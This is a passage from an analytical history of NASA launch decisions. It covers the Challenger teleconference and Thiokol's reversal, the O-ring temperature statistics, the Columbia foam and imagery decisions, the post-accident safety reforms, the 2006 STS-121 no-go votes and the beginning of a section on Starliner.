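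By about 10:30, the contractor, Thiokol, had recommended against launching, and Marshall's senior engineer on the call had said he would respect that. Thiokol only had to hold its position, but Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer with his colleagues.

### The caucus and the reversal

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah operation, opened it by saying that a management decision was needed. About ten engineers were present, but by Boisjoly's account only he and Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson went to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he realised he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, then gave up too. He testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching.

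Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president, Calvin Wiggins, then held a final review among themselves. Lund, the head of engineering, had presented the advice against launching. Mason asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat", and Lund changed his position.

The managers relied on two technical arguments. In a test, an O-ring had still sealed with 0.125 inch of rubber cut away, which they took to be three times the worst erosion so far. They also expected the secondary ring to seal if the primary did not.

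Neither argument resolved the engineers' objection. The cut-ring test showed how much damage a ring could take and still seal, but the engineers doubted that a cold ring would get into position in time. The margin was also smaller than three; Mulloy later put it at two and a half. NASA no longer classified the secondary ring as a dependable backup, and the engineers thought the cold made it even less dependable.

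Thiokol rejoined the call at about eleven. Kilminster read out a handwritten rationale and recommended launching. According to a line quoted in *Examples and applications*, the temperature data were "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby". Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed a fax that reached Kennedy at about 11:45.

Before the call ended, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed or had further comments. Nobody answered. Boisjoly was still in the room in Utah, but he believed managers were entitled to decide once they had heard the engineers, and he felt he had done all he could. McDonald had argued against launching during the caucus, but only with the people beside him at Kennedy, while the line was muted. He had spoken once on the open line, to ask Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy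 took this remark as support for launching.

Reinartz's question meant that silence counted as agreement. An engineer who objected at that point would have had to contradict four of his own executives in front of their customer. In a go/no-go poll, someone would have asked Boisjoly and McDonald by name, or at least asked the head of each group to answer.

### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly testified that the meeting reversed NASA's usual rule. Quoting a colleague, he said the engineers were expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund similarly said that he had spent years having to convince Marshall the motor was ready, but that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He could not prove it, and he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

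Feynman pointed out at the hearings that nobody could have met that standard honestly. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so an engineer who claimed on 27 January to have proved that cold joints always fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could show that the risk had gone up by an unknown amount. Under the normal rule, that was enough to stop a launch until somebody found out more.

Some participants noticed no reversal. Robison and colleagues cite Thiokol's Brian Russell, who thought the call was much like a flight readiness review, and Hardy, who argued that nobody in their right mind would knowingly take a greater risk to save a few hours. Mason said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider and said the company itself had asked for the caucus.

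Even if all of that is true, the burden of proof could still have shifted. Marshall's managers were used to questioning contractors hard. Contractors normally argued that their hardware was ready, so a weak answer delayed the flight. This time Thiokol was arguing against launching, so a weak answer allowed the flight to go ahead. The shift could have happened without anyone intending it, which may be why Lund missed it.

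### Mulloy's defence

Mulloy argued that Thiokol was trying to change the rules at the last minute. The launch commit criteria had no limit on joint temperature, and NASA had flown 24 times under them. With a new limit of 53°F, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. He later acknowledged saying something like this, but thought only people at Kennedy had heard it.

Mulloy had a reasonable case against setting the limit at 53°F. It was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and nobody had shown that joints were safe above it and unsafe below it. He could also cite two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed quickly enough, but those tests used a full-size ring and groove in a laboratory device, not a complete joint with putty. The coldest test he knew of with the ring and putty together was at 40°F.

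McDonald made a stronger argument at Kennedy during the caucus. He understood that NASA had qualified the motor for 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy answered that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading "asinine", because the propellant was such a good insulator that its average temperature would hardly change in several hours of extreme cold. He could see why NASA might dispute 53°F, but not why it would accept a recommendation to launch below 40°F. He said he would not want to explain that decision to a board of inquiry.

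McDonald's point also undermines the appeal to the launch commit criteria. Mulloy treated the omission of a joint temperature limit from the criteria as permission to launch, even though he could not point to a test of the whole joint in such cold.

The managers also did not receive the next morning's temperature readings, for the same reason. Between seven and nine, an inspection team with an infrared instrument measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the rear of the right one, which later failed. The team did not report the readings because no launch criterion covered surface temperatures.

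### Why the launch managers never heard

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the weather at sea. High winds had forced the booster recovery ships to turn back towards the coast, and NASA might lose the parachutes. Aldrich decided to go ahead with the launch anyway. Neither man told him about the argument over the seals, which had ended about 15 minutes earlier.

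Mulloy explained that the launch criteria required a discussion of the weather in the recovery area. No criterion covered the temperature of the joints, so in his view nobody needed a waiver, and Level III had already settled the issue. The written rules therefore required that Aldrich be told about a question involving parachutes, but left a dispute about the crew's safety to Mulloy's judgment.

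Lucas asked about the matter when he reached the launch control center at about 5 a.m. Reinartz and Mulloy told him that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it, and they showed him Kilminster's fax. Lucas also knew that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. He did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because the reporting line ran through Reinartz, not him.

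When the Mission Management Team met at nine, it discussed ice on the launch pad but apparently not the O-rings. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

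Aldrich said that the program's rules required managers to bring critical problems to him and then to Moore. He concluded that the booster managers had not thought this problem important enough to report. He also found that earlier warnings had bypassed his office. Marshall had given headquarters the August 1985 briefing without involving him, and had used a budget he did not control to order new motor casings for testing joint designs.

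Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Thomas said that NASA would not have launched below 53°F. Both spoke after seven people had died, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done that night. Still, senior managers would have learned from a call that the contractor's engineers recommended against launching, which they had not heard in the August briefing.

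### Rockwell's warning about ice

Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, had a separate concern about ice on the launch pad. To keep the pad's pipes from freezing overnight, NASA had left water running slowly through them, which it had never done before. By about two in the morning, large amounts of ice had formed on the tower beside the shuttle.

Rockwell's engineers in California had about an hour to prepare advice for the nine o'clock meeting. They calculated that falling ice would not reach the orbiter, but they could not tell what would happen to ice on the launch platform when the engines lit, or whether air rushing into the boosters would pull ice towards the shuttle. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers at Kennedy by phone to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not think it was safe to launch.

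At the meeting, Robert Glaysher told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". His colleague Martin Cioffoletti said Rockwell did not have enough data to be sure that nothing would hit the orbiter. Neither said "no-go". Three senior NASA engineers and managers had looked at the ice and recommended launching. Aldrich understood that Rockwell would not give an unqualified "go" because of a small risk that it could not quantify, but he noted that Glaysher had not asked NASA to stop.

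Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, said that Rockwell's statement had not sounded like its usual way of giving a no-go. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, agreed that he had never said "no-go". He had told NASA that serious damage was unlikely but that he could not prove it would not happen. Kutyna said that in the launch conferences he knew, the answer had to be "go" or "no-go", not "maybe".

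The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and did not conclude that NASA had overridden a no-go. It noted that Rockwell had made no further objection after the meeting. It also criticised NASA for once again appearing to want a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but it had made the crew's emergency escape route slippery. The Commission thought the crew should have been told.

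Rockwell should have spoken more plainly. But NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe, and Rockwell told NASA that it could not do so. By that standard, NASA could tell that it lacked Rockwell's approval without hearing the word "no-go".

### The Commission's findings on the decision

The Presidential Commission made four findings about the launch decision:

1. The decision process had a serious flaw. A well-run system would have drawn attention to the growing doubts about the joint, and if the reviews had clearly stated the views of most of Thiokol's engineers, NASA might well not have launched when it did.
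2. NASA appeared to have waived launch constraints at the expense of flight safety, and no system made every level of management consider them.
3. Marshall's managers tended to keep potentially serious problems to themselves and try to solve them internally.
4. Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, in order to accommodate a major customer.

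Reinartz's own testimony supports the third finding. The fourth is harder to establish because it attributes a motive to Thiokol's managers. None of the people the Commission quotes about the caucus mentioned the contract, and Lund and Mason remembered an unemotional discussion of engineering facts. But in July 1985 Boisjoly had warned in a memorandum that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem in time. The Commission's inference is plausible, but the reversed burden of proof that Lund described can by itself explain his change of mind.

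### What the temperature record showed

The objection based on mission 61-A sounded convincing because gas had got past the seals at both 53°F and 75°F, so cold did not appear to be the cause. Managers who looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings found them spread over that range with no obvious pattern.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had included the flights without O-ring damage when they looked at the effect of temperature before the launch. The Presidential Commission included them and found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If the seven damaged flights had been spread at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Even so, the link between cold and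 damage is much clearer when the undamaged flights are included.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley carried out a fuller analysis in 1989. Teaching notes from the University of Waterloo use their paper to show what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data. The authors used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, in this case temperature. Montana State University course material fits a model of this kind to 23 earlier flights:

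ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.205 − 0.118 × T

Here p is the probability of heat damage or blow-by at any one field joint, and T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Each ten-degree drop slightly more than triples the odds of damage. The equation gives a probability of about 3 per cent per joint at 75°F and 26 per cent at 53°F. At 31°F, roughly the temperature at Challenger's launch, it gives 82 per cent, or damage at about five of the six joints.

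Damage to an O-ring did not necessarily destroy a shuttle, since hot gas also had to get past the secondary ring. Allowing for this, Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut that to about 2 per cent.

Such figures are uncertain. An earlier analysis in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* estimated a 95 per cent chance of erosion at each primary ring at 31°F, with a 90 per cent interval from 50 to 100 per cent. The interval is wide because the forecast temperature was 22 degrees lower than on any flight in the data. Leak-check pressure had no statistically significant effect on erosion in the field joints, although NASA and Thiokol had blamed it for much of the damage.

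The committee could not estimate from flight data how often a damaged secondary ring would fail, because none had. In July 1985 Boisjoly had called the outcome in such a case a "jump ball". If that means even odds, and the six joints behave independently, the committee's other figures imply about a one in five chance of losing the shuttle. The committee put the normal risk for a pair of solid rocket motors of mature design at about one in 25.

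By any of these estimates, Challenger was more likely to survive than not, which helps explain why the engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. If the shuttle had survived, managers could have cited the flight against the next objection to launching in the cold.

### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' charts in his book *Visual Explanations*. Thiokol had prepared 13 charts, but none showed damage against temperature for all the flights. They left out 92 per cent of the temperature data and the flights without damage. Tufte also thought the engineers were wrong to concentrate on blow-by. The 75°F flight had blow-by but no erosion, so nobody could have used it against them if they had emphasised erosion. Tufte drew a graph of damage against temperature and claimed that if the engineers had shown it, "no one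 would have dared to risk the Challenger".

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data for such a graph. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two relevant flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the other flights, along with much other information, and received none of it. To calculate the O-ring temperatures, they also needed a record of how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. On 51-C, the rings were at 53°F although the air had warmed to 64°F by launch.

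They also defend the engineers' focus on blow-by, because the engineers expected cold to make the rings seal too late. The soot from blow-by on 51-C was black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while on 61-A it was light grey and covered only 30 to 40 degrees. Finally, they accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures on his graph.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this paper, but its argument about the missing data is strong. The engineers had about six hours between hearing the forecast and presenting their case, too little time to reconstruct the temperature history of 24 flights. The Commission found that both organisations were responsible for not collecting the data earlier. The complaint about Tufte's temperature scale matters less, because the Commission described its own figures as joint temperatures and found the same pattern.

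According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed. But NASA had decided in August to keep flying, so the engineers felt they could argue only for a temperature limit. This was a weak position because blow-by had also occurred at 75°F. That suggested the joint was unsafe even in warm weather, which was a reason to stop flying altogether, but during the call it counted as evidence that their 53°F limit was arbitrary.

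Tufte's graph would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, but it might not have stopped the launch. Mason testified that the caucus had accepted that a cold primary ring might seal more slowly and let some gas past. The managers went ahead because they thought the primary ring could survive more erosion and the secondary would seal behind it. A graph of earlier flights could not have shown them how the secondary would behave at 31°F.

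## Columbia, NASA's reforms and the 2006 launch over recorded objections

The Presidential Commission on Challenger made nine groups of recommendations in June 1986, and NASA adopted many of them. The shuttle flew again in 1988 and completed 87 missions without losing a crew. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up about 16 minutes before landing, and its seven crew members died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken the front edge of the left wing. NASA knew that foam had been coming off the tank for more than 20 years.

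### What became of the 1986 reforms

Several of the Commission's recommendations dealt with launch decisions. It wanted the program manager to control funding and work at every center, so that project managers such as Mulloy would answer to him in practice as well as on paper. It asked NASA to write a policy on imposing and removing launch constraints, to record readiness reviews and Mission Management Team meetings, and to have the crew's commander or a representative attend the readiness review. It also wanted a flight rate that NASA's resources could support.

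The Commission recommended a headquarters safety office that would be independent of the programs and have direct authority over safety work across the agency. An associate administrator would run it and report directly to the head of NASA. NASA set up the office in July 1986, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), it never had the authority that the Commission intended. The associate administrator wrote policy but did not command the safety staff at the centers, who got most of their funding from the programs they were checking. A program in effect bought safety work from a center and chose how much to buy.

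The General Accounting Office concluded in 1990 that NASA had no independent and effective safety organisation. It recommended central funding, which NASA did not introduce. In 1999 an outside review team found that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 another outside group suggested giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to the flight certificate, so that it could stop any launch.

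Meanwhile NASA had cut back its own checking. In 1996 it began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and it later removed more than half of the mandatory inspection points. By 2003 the program manager had only one person on his safety staff. A division chief at Johnson advised the program on safety, represented the center and headquarters, and ran the pre-launch safety assessment, so he was assessing his own work.

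NASA had also accumulated waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 entries rated Criticality 1 or 1R on its critical items list. Some were unavoidable because parts such as wings cannot have backups. But NASA had left more than 36 per cent of the waivers unreviewed for ten years.

### How foam became an accepted risk

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen at hundreds of degrees below zero, and its foam kept ice from forming on the outside. Machines sprayed on most of the foam, but technicians shaped some of it by hand, including two ramps over the bipod fittings, where struts joined the front of the orbiter to the tank.

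The shuttle's original requirements allowed no debris from the external tank's critical zone beyond normal wear from heating. They required the heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, because the designers expected nothing but tiny fragments. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, NASA replaced more than 300 damaged tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

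The first known loss from a bipod ramp came in June 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece broke away. NASA logged it as an In-Flight Anomaly, which requires a named organisation to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it does not threaten the vehicle or crew. This requirement works much like a launch constraint. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians repaired the tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing in the next flight's readiness papers about correcting the cause.

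After another large loss of foam in 1992, two NASA offices closed the same problem on different grounds. One called foam damage an "accepted risk", and the other said that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue. NASA defined an accepted risk as a real threat that people understood, could not completely eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. Over the years, managers came to use the two terms almost interchangeably.

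Foam did not really qualify as an accepted risk, because NASA did not understand it well enough. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* lists the conclusions that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off and had no qualified way to examine it after installation without damaging it. Nor was the problem unlikely to recur, since bipod foam had come off on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. Two of those losses had gone unnoticed until the Board had NASA search its old photographs.

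NASA had some quantitative work to build on. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that each mission had a one in 1,000 chance of losing the orbiter through tile failure, and that debris accounted for about 40 per cent of that risk. They attributed 85 per cent of the risk to 15 per cent of the tile area, so engineers could have concentrated protection there. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, did not make full use of it.

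The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the same normalization of deviance in the foam decisions as in the O-ring decisions. The parallel is strong, though the Board wrote that NASA had lowered the booster joint's criticality rating before Challenger, when NASA had raised it. The Board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers left about the O-rings. It thought Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette was unfair, because a player knows that he may die. That is a reasonable defence of the managers who dealt with foam, but it works less well for the O-rings, since Boisjoly had warned in writing of the danger to the crew six months before the launch.

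### The readiness review of October 2002

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into mission STS-112, ground cameras recorded debris falling from the tank. It was a piece of the left bipod ramp, measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches, and it gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as managers had done with every earlier bipod loss they knew about. The control board, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, decided against this. Dittemore instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

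Unlike an anomaly, which NASA had to address before the next flight, an action needed only a due date. This one was due on 5 December, more than three weeks after the planned launch of the next mission, STS-113. Managers later moved the due date past Columbia's flight as well.

The tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, defended flying at the STS-113 readiness review on 31 October. His slides argued that:

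- foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue, and had not caused serious damage in 112 flights;
- the design of the ramp had not changed;
- people with more than 20 years' experience had done the work;
- the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than on previous flights.

The second claim was wrong because NASA had changed the design. The technicians' experience was not reassuring either, because equally careful work had gone into the ramp that had just failed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the last claim could just as accurately have been a warning that the next flight was as likely to lose foam as the earlier ones.

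The headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would stay on in that area. It had counted flights since the last known loss and treated both ramps as equally likely to shed. One loss in 61 flights, with two ramps each, would give a loss rate of about 1 in 120 per ramp. But nobody had ever seen the right ramp lose foam, and the count started too late to include three known losses from the left ramp.

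Bryan O'Connor, the associate administrator for safety, did examine Smelser's case closely, along with an old hazard report on debris. The group then agreed to call foam an accepted risk instead of denying that it was a safety issue. This was more honest, but it led to no new analysis or change to the tank. They signed the certificate, and STS-113 flew. The readiness papers for Columbia's flight didn't discuss the STS-112 foam loss, because program rules required discussion only of events classified as anomalies.

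### The date for Node 2

STS-113 was due to bring home a space station crew nearing their agreed limit of 180 days in orbit. A long delay would also have disrupted the plan to launch Node 2, a section of the station, on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA thought it had to meet this date to keep the support of the White House and Congress.

The plan required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In the program managers' monthly briefings to the head of NASA, Sean O'Keefe, more than half of the slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before Node 2. In December 2002 the managers expected to be one or two months late, but they kept the official target.

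The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date "an artificial requirement". Senior managers denied undue pressure, but many employees disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported the employees. It was more careful about the effect on particular decisions, saying that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two foam strikes. The strongest evidence of that influence is that managers first declined to call a known loss of foam from the bipod area an anomaly when an anomaly could have delayed a flight they badly needed.

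### The requests for pictures of Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 for a 16-day science mission. A piece of the left bipod ramp hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. According to a case study by NASA (2013), nobody noticed the strike until routine reviews of the launch photographs the next day.

The film showed the impact but not what it had done to the wing. Engineers at several centers started working on the problem without waiting for orders, and the Debris Assessment Team formed at Johnson. The engineers wanted the Department of Defense to photograph Columbia in orbit. An early request went directly from Kennedy to the military. The assessment team, which Rodney Rocha co-led, made another through Johnson's engineering directorate.

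Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked colleagues who needed the pictures. When nobody would claim a formal requirement, she had the request withdrawn on 22 January. NASA apologised to the Defense Department for not using the proper channels. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he did not send it to the managers who made the decision.

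According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures without telling them how. The engineers could hardly show that the wing was badly damaged without seeing it. The Board concluded that NASA had once again reversed the burden of proof. It thought a manager should instead have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

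Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a model for predicting how deeply small debris would penetrate the tiles. This piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the debris in the model's calibration tests. The Boeing staff in Houston were running the analysis for the first time without supervision from more experienced colleagues in California. Crater also had little bearing on the wing's front edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, not tiles. An influential tile expert reassured managers about the strike, but he was not qualified to judge damage to reinforced carbon-carbon.

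When the team briefed engineering managers, it called its analysis incomplete and uncertain but left out a slide about the need for better pictures. At the Mission Management Team, the 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item that omitted the uncertainties. When Ham asked whether anyone had anything else to say, the engineers said nothing, as engineers had in the Challenger teleconference. Safety staff, whom nobody had thought to invite to the Challenger call, attended the Columbia meetings but only listened and agreed.

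Managers later told the Board that there had been no safety-of-flight issue and that they could not have done anything. The first claim depended on the reasoning from the October readiness review, but Ham had written to Dittemore on 21 January, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Her main concern was that the next shuttle mission would need a better rationale. Managers made the second claim even though nobody had studied the options during the flight. The Board later described a repair and a rescue by another shuttle, either of which might have saved the crew if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

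Pictures of Columbia's damage would not have guaranteed the right decision. In December 1988, after debris hit Atlantis, NASA had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, said the orbiter looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun, but the damage still surprised engineers on the ground when Atlantis landed. The orbiter had lost a tile and might have burned through there without the thick aluminium plate that happened to lie underneath. But the managers in 1988 did look for damage without first requiring proof that it was dangerous.

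### The Columbia board's criteria for independence

The Board concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The shuttle program controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers. The safety staff depended on the program for money and lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. The Board also thought readiness reviews made nobody accountable, because they sought agreement and collected signatures from everyone.

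The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked outside NASA for better models. The U.S. Navy's reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders encouraged minority opinions, and when nobody offered one, management had to examine the proposal critically itself. In the Navy's submarine safety program, created after the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963, a program manager could not adjust a safety requirement without approval from the separate organisations that owned and verified it.

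The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches checked this way failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. Independent checking may explain part of that gap, but the two groups could also have differed in their rockets and in how much customers spent on preparation.

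On these models, the Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would:

- set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- analyse hazards and trends across the whole shuttle;
- verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch.

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the program's schedule or costs. Under these rules the authority would have decided whether the STS-112 foam loss was an anomaly, and Mulloy could not have waived his own O-ring constraint. A second recommendation was to give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle program's safety staff.

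The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) allowed NASA to fly again before completing these changes, but required a detailed plan for them before the next launch, followed by annual reports to Congress. It predicted that vigilance would fade as memories of the accident did, and it left enforcement to the White House and Congress.

### What NASA built

NASA announced the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in July 2003, a month before the Board published its report. The center, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia, runs its own tests and analyses of difficult technical problems, and anyone at NASA can ask it to examine one. Its first director, Ralph Roe, had managed the shuttle's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight. The center can give a worried engineer the data that Rocha and Boisjoly lacked, but it has no power to stop a launch.

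That power belongs to the technical authorities, to the extent that anyone below the head of NASA has it. The first version of this system, in 2005, put NASA's chief engineer in charge and made individual specialists responsible for particular requirements. Its replacement works through the engineering and safety organisations at each center, with a parallel line for crew health. A program's chief engineer works with the program manager every day but reports to the center's engineering director and, above that director, to NASA's chief engineer.

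When a decision leaves some risk to safety, the manager must obtain the relevant technical authority's agreement and formally accept the risk. If the risk is to people, those who will bear it, or their representative, must also consent. A manager who disagrees with a technical authority can take the dispute to the next level of management. Under the rules, it is preferable to resolve the dispute before anyone acts, but the manager may proceed in the meantime after telling the higher levels.

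NASA also created a formal dissent procedure that people without any special authority can use. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or ask for a higher-level review. If they ask for a review, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their arguments and their recommendations. The next manager up decides and records the decision, and the dissenter can keep appealing as far as the Administrator, who heads NASA.

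| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who decides a dispute or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | Center leadership, with approval from headquarters for senior posts | Budgets outside the program's control | Successive levels of management, up to the Administrator |
| Engineering and Safety Center | Headquarters appoints the director | Headquarters | It gives advice, and the responsible managers decide |
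| Formal dissent | Nobody; any team member can use it | No separate budget | The next manager up, then higher levels to the Administrator |

This meets the Board's test on money fairly well. It only partly meets the test on waivers, because the program needs the technical authority's agreement but can appeal a refusal, ultimately to the Administrator, who is also responsible for the schedule and the budget. The Board's own design had the same limit, because it wanted headquarters to fund the authority and did not say what should happen if the Administrator disagreed with the authority.

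### The "no-go" votes on STS-121

Discovery flew STS-114, the first mission after the Columbia accident, in July 2005. BTW Media reports that an independent task group had found that NASA met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before flight. Discovery's tank then shed another large piece of foam, from a long ramp that shielded cables and pipes from the airflow. The foam missed the orbiter, but NASA stopped flying again.

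For the next mission, STS-121, engineers removed that ramp. They had not yet found a better design for the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam over the brackets that held the pipes to the tank. This foam could also come off, and NASA's hazard assessment put that risk in its worst category, meaning that a catastrophic result was probable over the life of the program.

At the readiness review in June 2006, O'Connor, still the safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, recorded "no-go". They wanted NASA to redesign the ice/frost ramps first. Michael Griffin, who had succeeded O'Keefe as Administrator, heard their case and decided to launch.

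O'Connor and Scolese objected to the risk to the vehicle. In a joint statement, they said foam might come off and damage Discovery, but that they did not believe this threatened the crew's safe return. If the damage was too serious for a landing, the astronauts could stay on the space station until another shuttle came for them. Both men accepted that Griffin had heard their arguments and made an informed decision, and neither appealed.

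Griffin used the same distinction. He argued that foam damage would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where the crew could inspect the heat shield with a new sensor boom. They might be able to repair any damage, and if not, they could wait on the station. He was prepared to risk the vehicle, and said he would favour ending the program if NASA lost another one.

Program managers also had an engineering reason for leaving the ice/frost ramps unchanged. Removing the long ramp greatly changed the airflow around the tank, and they wanted to see the effect in flight before making another big change. A hurried new design might also have shed more foam than the old one.

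Griffin also argued that if NASA waited, it would have to fly more often in the shuttle's last years, and he thought that kind of schedule pressure had contributed to earlier accidents. The White House had decided to retire the shuttle in 2010, and NASA needed more than a dozen flights before then to finish the station. His reasoning is sound if the deadline is fixed. But NASA had treated the Node 2 date as fixed too, and the shuttle's retirement eventually slipped to 2011, with the last flight that July.

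The risk to Discovery's crew was smaller than the risk to the shuttle itself, because the crew had an inspection boom, a space station to shelter in and a rescue plan. Columbia's crew had none of these. But the plan would work only if astronauts found the damage, the station could support a larger crew for weeks, and NASA could launch a rescue shuttle whose tank had the same kind of foam ramps.

The reforms clearly worked in one respect. In 1986 the objections of Thiokol's engineers never reached Aldrich or Moore. In 2006 the two most senior technical officials put their objections in writing. The person with final authority heard them before he decided, and he defended his decision in public. The astronauts knew what the argument was about, and nobody asked O'Connor or Scolese to prove that the foam would come off.

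O'Connor and Scolese could not stop the launch. Under the 2002 "three keys" proposal, one refusal from an independent safety body would have been enough to stop it. Griffin's defenders can argue that someone has to weigh technical risk against the other consequences of delay, and that this is the agency head's job. His critics can point out that he was also the official under the most pressure to finish the station. The case tells us little about how well the system protects junior engineers, because O'Connor and Scolese could speak to Griffin directly.

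Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later. Some foam came off, but inspections found no damage that ruled out a normal landing. The safe flight does not settle who was right. Suppose, for illustration, that the objectors had put the chance of losing the vehicle at 1 in 50 and Griffin had put it at 1 in 200. A safe flight would have been 98 per cent likely on the objectors' estimate and 99.5 per cent likely on Griffin's, so one success barely favours either. It would take about 150 safe flights in a row to favour Griffin's estimate by ten to one, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in total. Even if O'Connor and Griffin had agreed on the odds, they could still have disagreed about whether finishing the station on time was worth the risk of losing an orbiter.

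## Starliner in 2024 and Artemis II in 2026

On 5 June 2024 NASA launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. They were due to spend one to two weeks in space but came home more than nine months later on another company's spacecraft. In April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon with a type of heat shield that had lost chunks of material on its only previous return from the Moon. NASA had had technical authorities and a formal dissent procedure for many years before both flights. In both cases managers knew about the fault before launch and had to judge whether they understood it well enough to put people on board.

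### Starliner's record before the crew flew

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid companies to carry its astronauts to the space station. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the 2014 fixed-price contracts at $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. NASA wanted two different vehicles so that it could still fly astronauts if one had a fault. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing fell years behind and had to pay most of its extra costs, which passed $2 billion.

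Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, described Starliner's earlier problems in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026). According to the letter, a timing error on the first uncrewed test, in December 2019, made the capsule fire its thrusters far too often. It reached the wrong orbit and lost the use of ten thrusters. In August 2021, a countdown test found 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut, and the launch was called off. The second uncrewed test flew in May 2022 and went mostly to plan, but three rear thrusters failed.

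Isaacman complained that investigators of these flights often stopped at the immediate cause and fixed that, or accepted the problem as unexplained. Some of the diagnoses were wrong. Mulloy's team had reasoned much the same way about the failed nozzle seal in 1985.

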